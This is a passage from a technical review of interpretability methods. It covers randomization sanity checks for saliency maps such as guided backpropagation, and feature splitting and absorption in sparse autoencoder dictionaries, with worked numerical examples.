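*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network block by block, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. When they ignored the signs, the similarity stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. This happens because the multiplication carries the photograph into the result whatever the gradient is.

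This case had already caused a dispute. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly objected in *A Note about* (2018) that the signs of the scores matter. Under each of their maps they printed the sum of its raw scores, which approximates the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for a black image. Rescaling a map for display discards that sum. Adebayo and colleagues replied in the longer paper that a viewer usually cannot see such a property in the picture. Both points are correct, because the scores depend on the network but a person looking at the picture may not notice.

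### Retraining on shuffled labels

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled labels until they exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images, but the networks did no better than chance on new images. Their weights are not random, but they contain no information about how a zero differs from a six.

The plain gradient map changed substantially from that of a network trained on the correct labels, and the GradCAM map broke into more disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly, so this result is milder than the one for random weights. But the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only this map would have had no reason to suspect the labels were meaningless.

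### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network and usually requires no training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, as measured by SSIM. The researchers also erased everything except the edges from a photograph and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

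The edges in a photograph often belong to the object that the network classifies. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. A viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird in the photograph sees the bird outlined and takes the outline as an explanation.

Edges are a poor guide to how a network classifies images when it relies on something else. In *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) generated pictures of a uniform grey circle among small noisy squares. The class depended on the circle's brightness in alternating bands, so values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240 all belonged to the same class. A network reached 98.2% accuracy, which it could not have done from the circle's shape. Because guided backpropagation tends to emphasize edges whether or not they matter, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy modified it to measure the effect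 of adding small patterns to the image instead of changing single pixels. In their example of a successful map, the circle's interior stood out. But the contrast at the circle's border also reveals its brightness, so the task alone does not prove that the network used the interior.

### Edges from a single filter

The rule that deletes negative signals is not the only source of edges. In the one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues, where the gradient depends on the image only through the ReLU switches, even the plain gradient outlines them. A row of eight pixels shows how:

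1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5

An arbitrary filter with the weights (−2, 1, 0.5) has a response of −0.5 in the dark area and −2.5 in the bright area, so the ReLU is off in both. It is on only at the two positions where the filter straddles the boundary, with responses of 1.5 and 5.5. The gradient is therefore zero except at the four pixels nearest the boundary, where it is −2, −1, 1.5 and 0.5. If the signs of the filter are reversed, the ReLU is on in the flat areas and off at the two boundary positions. The gradient is then 0.5 throughout the flat areas and −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1 at the same four pixels. Both gradient maps show the boundary, even though the filter is untrained.

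The edge in the map comes from the architecture, and guided backpropagation gives the same map as the plain gradient here. The network adds up the responses, so every ReLU receives a signal of 1 from above and there is no negative signal to delete.

In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient produces noise, while guided backpropagation recovers the image. So the architecture and the explanation rule both contribute to the artifact.

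### What "independent of the model" can mean

Adebayo and colleagues report that the guided maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer they randomized. This seems to conflict with the VGG-16 experiments of Nie and colleagues, where the early convolutional layers clearly affected the map. The order of randomization cannot fully explain the difference, because both groups also compared a fully trained network with a fully random one.

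A likelier explanation is that the two groups looked for different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps were overall, and outlines that appear in both maps keep them similar. Nie and colleagues looked mainly at the background. A map can gain a background and keep its outlines, so both descriptions can be accurate. For an X-ray on an empty background, the map has little background detail to gain. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the two groups also used different networks.

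Later measurements support Nie and colleagues on the early layers. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the top down and from the bottom up. Guided backpropagation's maps seemed almost unaffected when the randomization started at the top, but changed more when it started at the bottom. The maps from every method they tested changed to some degree.

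The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* calls some methods "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". For guided backpropagation, this is too strong if it means the map depends only on the photograph. It is fair to say that the outlines would appear without any training, and that the map contains very little information about the later layers, where the network determines the class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* more cautiously calls the maps "visually largely independent" of the parameters. It presents this as an empirical finding, not a theorem, and concludes that such a map cannot by itself support strong claims about a particular model's reasoning.

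### Whether the test images decide the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good saliency map of a trained network highlights that digit, but so could the map of a random network that responds to whatever is in the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from the two networks may therefore reflect the choice of task and not a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, could have the same problem.

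In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld correct for it by averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_{t}\big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained one. The original test covers only natural tasks such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, for which they knew what a correct map should show:

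- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On an ordinary, whole digit, the guided map of this network clearly differed from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the guided maps highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
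- They placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of classes that determined the label and one from a group that did not. For an espresso next to a baboon, the correct answer was "espresso". A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on such pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its guided map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network, and from one without the fine-tuning, highlighted both.

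An edge detector would have outlined the baboon too, so these examples are good evidence that training can meaningfully change a guided map, even though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye.

These results are weaker evidence that the map explains a particular decision. A network whose task never requires detecting baboons may learn to block baboon-like patches in its convolutional layers, and the guided map would then omit the baboon whichever class the user asked about. Yona and Greenfeld made the maps only for the correct label, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

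They accept that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model, but they object that this principle rules out too few methods. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the test on the artificial tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Noise can earn a good score

Another objection concerns the similarity measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise does very well on them. SSIM is a product of two factors, one of which is

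$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so when C₂ is small the factor is close to zero. That counts as the best possible result, because the test rewards maps that change.

Adebayo and colleagues had measured this themselves and found an SSIM below 0.001 between two random maps. They were checking whether a high score means that two maps are similar, and it does. But a low score does not show that a map responded to the change in the network, because two random maps also score low. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's success in the randomization tests.

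Hedström and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap between methods comes from noise. Before comparing the maps, they averaged each one over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image, which removes much of the noise. The similarity scores of the gradient methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation barely moved. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise does distort the comparison, but the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the gap.

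Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version of the test that doesn't use similarity scores. It randomizes the whole network and calculates

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's pixel scores. A faithful map should become more disordered, so a higher q is better. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this version, which reverses the verdict of Adebayo and colleagues.

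The reversal may be weak evidence about explanations. A gradient map is already noisy, so its entropy can't rise much. A guided map of a trained network resembles a sparse pencil drawing, and randomization brings the background back. The entropy test could be giving a high score for that change, which has little to do with the network's choice of class.

### What survives when the top layers are random

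Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay blank in the map. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that random weights give the weak group the larger positive contribution is about 3%. That chance rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones.

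Shortcut connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. An explanation of the network's output shouldn't change much if the output has hardly changed.

This defence does not cover the last stage of the test, when no trained layers are left. Another limit is that in the experiments of Hedström and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy fell to chance as soon as they had randomized one layer, whether at the top or the bottom. A map meant to explain why the network chose a class should change at that point, but a map of the regions that feed into the output, whatever the output is, need not. Much of the disagreement is about which of these a saliency map should be.

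Guided backpropagation does well on a test of the more modest purpose. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each, one after another, with blurred copies. The network's confidence fell faster when guided backpropagation chose the regions than when the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. But blurring mainly removes edges and texture, so a map that marks edges will pick regions where there is a lot to remove. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control.

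### What passing and failing establish

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank methods that pass the test. Their 2022 abstract described the test as "often overestimated", which they softened to "can be overinterpreted" in the conference version (Binder et al., 2023).

Failing a randomization test shows that what the two maps share is not evidence about the randomized weights or labels. If the researcher randomized only the top layers, the failure applies only to those layers. A map that fails can still locate the object correctly.

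Passing a randomization test shows only that the map changed along with the network. A method that produced new random noise for each network would also pass with an excellent score, even though its maps would explain nothing.

The result also depends on both the method and the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three systems that locate objects in photographs. They rated the maps' sensitivity to randomization by eye on 15 images, with higher scores for more sensitive maps. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to delete and returns the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern, a different artifact that affected the test itself by keeping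 the SSIM high.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The weight test has become a routine check for new methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built an image classifier whose class logits are sums of contributions from separate image patches, so the contributions themselves form a saliency map. When they randomized the network from the top down, the resulting maps' correlations with the originals were below 0.5. They concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but passing the test cannot establish that. The network's design is better evidence, as is a test in which they started from a blank image and restored regions in order of importance. On ImageNet, the average class probability over this process was 0.57 with their maps and 0.49 with GradCAM's.

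Guided backpropagation is still used, often with its original justification. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of several kinds of image classifier with where people look, introduces it as an improvement on noisy gradients. Agreement with human gaze would be weak support for such maps, as it was in the study by Goyal and colleagues, because a map that shows only outlines can also match where people look.

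Medical researchers also use guided backpropagation. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) concerns a heart condition in which an extra electrical pathway changes the shape of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. Its methods section presents guided backpropagation as a way to measure how relevant each part of the signal is to the network's output. The image-recovery argument also applies to one-dimensional signals, as long as the network is convolutional. One typical sign of the condition is a slurred start to the steepest part of the heartbeat, and edge-detecting filters respond to steep changes. A map that highlights this part could therefore reflect the diagnosis or only the shape of the trace. Running the method again on a network trained with shuffled diagnoses would help distinguish the two.

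## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

When researchers train sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same activations, any change in the latents comes from the dictionary, not the network. Researchers disagree about whether a larger dictionary finds detail that a smaller one missed or creates distinctions that are absent from the network.

### From one base64 latent to many

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. They studied its *MLP*, the layer's block of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

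One latent in the smallest dictionary responded to base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Together, the three latents covered roughly the same tokens as the single latent. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The third latent's top examples contained base64 that decodes to ordinary text characters, while those of the other two did not.

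The division between letters and digits helps predict the next token, even though it looks arbitrary. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so "89" is always one token, and a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent promotes largely the same next tokens as the letter latent but gives digits much less weight.

Latents can merge as well as split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues traced a group of latents for technical writing through the three dictionaries, linking two latents when their activations were similar enough. The larger dictionaries made finer distinctions, such as one between "the" and "a". But some latents in a larger dictionary were linked to several in the smaller one, so the links don't form a tree. They would naturally form one if the network stored general concepts with specific ones beneath them, and each larger dictionary reached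 further down the hierarchy.

### Two explanations for a cluster of latents

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". On this view, the network represents many closely related features in nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary covers each group with a single, broader latent. Dictionary size would then matter less than it seems to, because a small dictionary would summarize a large one.

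The rival explanation is that the sparsity penalty creates the narrow latents. Suppose the network represents the word "the" with a unit vector u and a physics context with a perpendicular unit vector v₁. On the word "the" in a physics text, the activation vector is u + v₁. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this vector with two activations of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along (u + v₁)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. A wide dictionary has room for one such latent per context, and training will favour them even if the network never uses "the in physics" as a unit.

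Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility themselves. They were surprised to find hundreds of latents for "the" in different kinds of text, and suggested that the L1 penalty might be pushing the dictionary too far towards sparsity.

The geometry of the latents does not settle the matter. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions from all three dictionaries, the base64 latents form a tight cluster. The conjecture explains this well: related features lead to similar predictions, so the network should give them similar directions. But the penalty would produce the same cluster. If v₂ is the direction for a mathematics context, perpendicular to the other two, the latents for "the in physics" and "the in mathematics" have a cosine similarity of

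$$\frac{u+v_1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+v_2}{\sqrt2}=\frac12,$$

because both contain u. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.05 of zero, so these two latents would look closely related.

### Different predictions from split latents

Split latents also promote different next tokens, which is better but still not strong evidence for the conjecture. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, one for "the" in machine learning texts promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in texts on gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

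In a one-layer model, though, the MLP's effect on the logits (here, the scores for each possible next token) is linear apart from a rescaling. If M is the matrix that turns a direction into logits, then

$$M(u+v_1)=Mu+Mv_1.$$

If the sparsity penalty produced a latent by adding a direction for "the" to one for machine learning contexts, that latent would still promote "dataset" and "classifier", even if the model had no dedicated feature for the combination. Even the digit latent could be the sum of a base64 direction and a general direction for single-digit tokens, since the tokenizer also joins digits in other text.

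Bricken and colleagues have a good argument that some of the narrow features are real. If the network represented "the" and physics only separately, their effects on each logit would simply add. For example, if "the" raised the logit of "Lagrangian" by 1 and a physics context raised it by 2, the two together would raise it by 3, even if 5 would give better predictions. To raise it by 5, the network has to respond to the combination itself, and training favors this because it improves predictions. The argument explains why the network might learn such features, but it doesn't identify which of the hundreds of latents for "the" correspond to one. One could test a narrow latent by checking whether it changes the logits in a way that the sum of the two general effects can't reproduce.

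Reproducibility has a similar limit, because a bias of the method would appear in every run. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a second transformer with a different random seed, the latents in the first dictionary had a median activation correlation of 0.72 with their closest counterparts, compared with 0.46 for the neurons. The latents are clearly not accidents of one run, but the researchers acknowledge that the features could come from dictionary learning "in some consistent way".

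### A random dictionary with a lower loss

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a case where the finer latents had no apparent meaning. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". The answer depends on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The order of the names has only two possible values.

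The researchers first built a dictionary by hand, averaging the activations of all prompts that share a value of an attribute, such as the order of the names. Three active vectors per prompt approximated the activations well. Replacing one vector with another changed the model's answer as intended. More than 80% of the time, the result matched that of inserting activations from a prompt that really differed in that attribute. Two vectors are therefore enough to describe and control the order of the names.

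SAEs trained on the same task did not find those two. In one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they split the order of the names into ten or more latents. Each fired on a small group of prompts with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them, though the latents could have served another purpose. In the same head, across a wide range of settings with up to 8,192 latents, the SAEs never found more than 22 latents for individual repeated names, although the data contained 216 names.

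Makelov and colleagues checked whether this was overfitting. SAEs trained with different random seeds or different data split the order in ways that were more alike than chance would explain. They also caution that a two-valued fact need not be part of the sparsest description of the activations, so splitting it may be a correct way to minimize the SAE's training loss. But minimizing that loss can fail to recover evident structure. In their example with two Gaussian clusters, 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best two.

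In the example, each data point is

$$x=\pm\mu+\varepsilon,$$

where a coin flip decides the sign, μ is a fixed vector of length 2, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. A flat boundary separates the clusters with over 95% accuracy. The obvious dictionary has one latent that points along μ and one along −μ. For each sparsity weight λ, the researchers tuned the scale and threshold of these two latents to get the lowest loss.

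The random dictionary's directions were drawn from the same distribution as the data. The dictionary was not trained, and only a common scale was tuned for each λ. The comparison stops at a λ of about 7 because beyond that the two-latent dictionary was active on fewer than 2% of the examples. More training data would not change the result, since the random dictionary is constructed without a training sample.

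The random dictionary has lower error because it fits the noise. The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which the cluster centre contributes 4 and the noise 100. Both latents of the obvious dictionary lie on one line, so even perfect reconstruction along that line would leave an average squared error of 99. Among 1,000 random directions, the one closest to a given data point usually has a dot product with it of more than 3 by chance. A single latent can remove squared error equal to the square of its dot product with the data point, here more than 9, whereas a latent along the line through the cluster centres removes about 5 on average. When the researchers trained SAEs on these data with many latents available, the SAEs also used many of them.

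Real activations may contain less noise relative to their structure, so the example shows only that this can happen. Still, it means that a lower loss is no evidence that the additional latents match anything the network distinguishes. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

### New information and finer descriptions

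Leask and colleagues sort the latents of a larger dictionary into those that add information and those that repeat it. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they can add a latent from a large SAE to a small one, a method they call *SAE stitching*. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has supplied information the small SAE lacked, and if it rises, the stitched SAE includes the same information twice.

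Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used the decoder directions as a shortcut. For GPT-2 small, they called a latent from the larger SAE *novel* if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error. Adding latents above the threshold, which they call *reconstruction latents*, tended to increase it unless the similar latents in the smaller SAE were removed at the same time.

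Their second-smallest SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in the smallest SAE, which had 768. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The same pattern held on average across all 657 latents.

The researchers then increased the SAE's size in steps from 768 latents to 12,288. At each step they first added the novel latents, which reduced the error and raised L0. Then they swapped groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. On average this reduced the error further and lowered L0, so the replacements represented much the same information with fewer active latents.

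Both explanations of splitting are therefore partly right. Small dictionaries miss some information, as the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues implies, and some of a larger dictionary's latents are sparser versions of ones the small dictionary already had. Some reconstruction latents also resemble several latents of the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues interpreted these as combinations and investigated them by training a second kind of SAE on the decoder directions of the first.

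Stitching has two weaknesses as a test of what the network represents. First, its results depend on a threshold. The latent for "the in physics" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a plain latent for "the", so it only just counts as a reconstruction latent. With a slightly stronger context direction it would count as novel, though about half of it would still be the direction for "the". The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 for the SAEs on another model, Gemma 2 2B, which shows how much the classification depends on judgement. Second, "novel" means only that the latent improves the reconstruction. A random latent from the example of Makelov and colleagues could pass that test by fitting noise.

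### Why an optimal dictionary must split

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked which latents can coexist in an optimal dictionary. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions, and it leaves out the encoder, so each data point gets the best possible code.

Take a latent for "dog" with direction w_p and activation p, and a latent for "labrador" with direction w_c and activation c. All labradors are dogs, so c is positive only where p is. For a small number ε, the two latents' joint contribution to the reconstruction can be rewritten as

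$$p\,w_p+c\,w_c=(p-\varepsilon c)\,w_p+c\,(w_c+\varepsilon w_p).$$

The reconstruction is exactly the same, but the "dog" latent now fires a little less on labradors, and the "labrador" direction has turned slightly towards "dog". The dog activation has fallen by εc. The new labrador direction has length of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the original two, so bringing it back to length one raises the labrador activation by εc cos θ. The L1 cost changes by

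$$-\varepsilon c\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

which is negative unless the two directions are identical. Whenever a dictionary contains a general latent and a specific one that fires only alongside it, there is a slightly different dictionary with a lower loss.

Dorrell derives this as a special case of a condition on any pair of latents. If z̄₂ is the average activation of latent 2, and latent 2 is sometimes off, then at an optimum −cos θ₁₂ must lie within the range of

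$$\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

over the inputs where latent 1 is off. This quantity is −1 when latent 2 is off and positive when it is more active than average. For two independent, sparse latents the range covers everything from −1 to above 1, so any angle is allowed. If latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador", the second is always off when the first is. The range shrinks to −1, and the only permitted angle is zero.

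A dictionary can avoid the conflict by dropping the general latent and keeping one for each breed. This is feature splitting, and the condition is easy to satisfy because no two breeds occur together. The dictionary can instead keep a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors, which is feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty would remove a general base64 latent from a large dictionary even if the network had a general concept of base64, so the latent's absence is not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

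The theory also implies that, if the number of latents is unlimited, there is always an optimal dictionary in which every data point has its own latent. For example, if a data point activates two perpendicular latents at 5 and 12, the total activation is 17. A single latent that points straight at the data point reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 13, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Fewer latents suffice if several data points lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, because one latent can represent them all at different strengths. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activations are unlikely to be arranged so neatly, so in the limit that Bricken and colleagues had in mind, the dictionary would be closer to a list of the training data than to a list of true features.

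In a test on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of about 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke the condition on the kind of web text used for training. The condition is easy to satisfy, because a pair needs only one token on which the specific latent fires strongly and the general one doesn't fire. Some pairs still failed when Dorrell ran the same SAE on code or on French and German Wikipedia, and violations became more common the further the activations came from the layer the SAE was trained on. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a certain grammatical latent was.

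### Latents that cut up a curve

A network may represent a continuous quantity, such as a position or a date, as a curve or surface in activation space, known as a *feature manifold*. A dictionary of separate directions can only cover the manifold piece by piece. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that manifolds might explain why splitting continues as dictionaries grow, in which case no finite number of pieces would be correct.

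Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle of radius one. Wider SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations, is enough to explain this. To reconstruct a point halfway between two neighbouring latents an angle δ apart, their activations must add up to 1/cos(δ/2). That is 1.41 with four latents around the circle, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the penalty, though by less and less, even though the arcs don't correspond to any divisions in the data.

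The concern is that tiling of this sort could use up latents that would otherwise find rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among features so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and L is the remaining loss. For features that are either present or absent, one latent each is enough, and the N latents go to the N most common features. For manifolds they assume that L(n) falls as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

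$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features a dictionary finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Nobody knows α or β for a real network, though the researchers' experiments give a reason for optimism. For points on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension.

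The encoder probably accounts for the difference. A latent fires when the activation vector's dot product with the latent's encoder direction is above a threshold. If all points have length one, a high threshold picks out a narrow arc. If lengths range from 0.5 to 2, a vector of length 2 that is 60 degrees from the encoder direction has a dot product of 1, while a vector of length 0.5 that points exactly along it has a dot product of 0.5. A threshold high enough to exclude the first vector also excludes the second. Dorrell's theory omits this limit because it has no encoder, so real SAEs may split less than the theory allows.

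Dense tiling should also leave many latents with a near neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few pairs with very high cosine similarity. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired across more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine tiling in these SAEs, but it doesn't rule out coarser tiling, since even 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of just under 0.97 with their neighbours.

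### Counting characters in a line

In the best-studied real example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) investigated how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that respond to this count. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and they overlap, so two latents are active at most counts.

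Measurements made without a dictionary show a single curve where a catalogue of latents would list ten separate features. The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents sit at intervals along the curve, and the reconstruction from them follows it closely, with slight kinks near each latent.

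The model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues accept the ten latents as a true description but call the extra pieces a "complexity tax", because the curve explains the same computation more simply. They say they probably would not have found the curve without the latents.

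Studies of other models support the curve interpretation. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer, trained only to predict line breaks, that developed a counting curve at the same time as its predictions became accurate. Deleting the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but mattered more as the curve formed. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE latents in open models that also respond most strongly around a particular position in the line. The automatic descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting, so someone relying on the descriptions might not realize that the latents belong together.

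The ten latents are pieces of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, although a larger dictionary might be expected to cut the curve more finely. They conclude that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues does not occur here, and suggest that the start of the line gives the tiling a fixed starting point. The stable ranges make the division less arbitrary, but the consistency could still come from assumptions the dictionaries share, and the averaged activations show no division into ten separate segments.

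They did find another kind of splitting. Three latents responded to counts of about 20 to 45, one at every line width, another mainly in text with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. The penalty could have produced the last two by combining the count with line width, just as it could produce "the in physics". But the model has to compare the count with the line width to break lines in the right place, so it may well represent some of these combinations itself.

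## Feature absorption and gaps in general latents

Feature absorption leaves gaps in a general latent. For example, a latent for words that start with S may fire on almost all of them but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also supplies the S direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem. Ordinary splitting is less harmful. When a latent for the letter L splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, both do what they appear to do. After absorption, a latent seems to have a simple meaning but has exceptions that don't appear in its strongest examples.

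### A parent feature and its child

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions of length one, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them exactly. They then made one of the rarer features, the child, appear only with the parent, still on 5% of inputs. The parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's latent now had a decoder direction that combined both features. The other two latents stayed correct.

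Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's. Leaving out the two independent features, the activation vector is 0, u or u + v. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all three exactly:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (parent, child) | Absorption (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

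With separate latents, the parent's latent is active on 25% of inputs and the child's on 5%, so an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. With absorption, the parent's latent is active on only 20%, and the average falls to 0.25.

The L1 penalty also falls, though by less. With unit-length decoder directions, the absorbing latent must have an activation of 1.41 to reconstruct u + v, as must the latent for "the in physics". The average penalty is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for separate latents, so the dictionary with the gap has the lower training loss.

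Absorption can also happen by degrees. Suppose the child's latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, so that it points along v + δu, and the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ when both features are present. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1 while the L1 cost falls. Their proof leaves the length of the decoder directions free, which gives a final cost of 0.25. With unit-length directions the cost is

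$$C(\delta) = 0.20 + 0.05\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right],$$

which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.27. Dorrell's calculation for "dog" and "labrador" describes one small step along this path.

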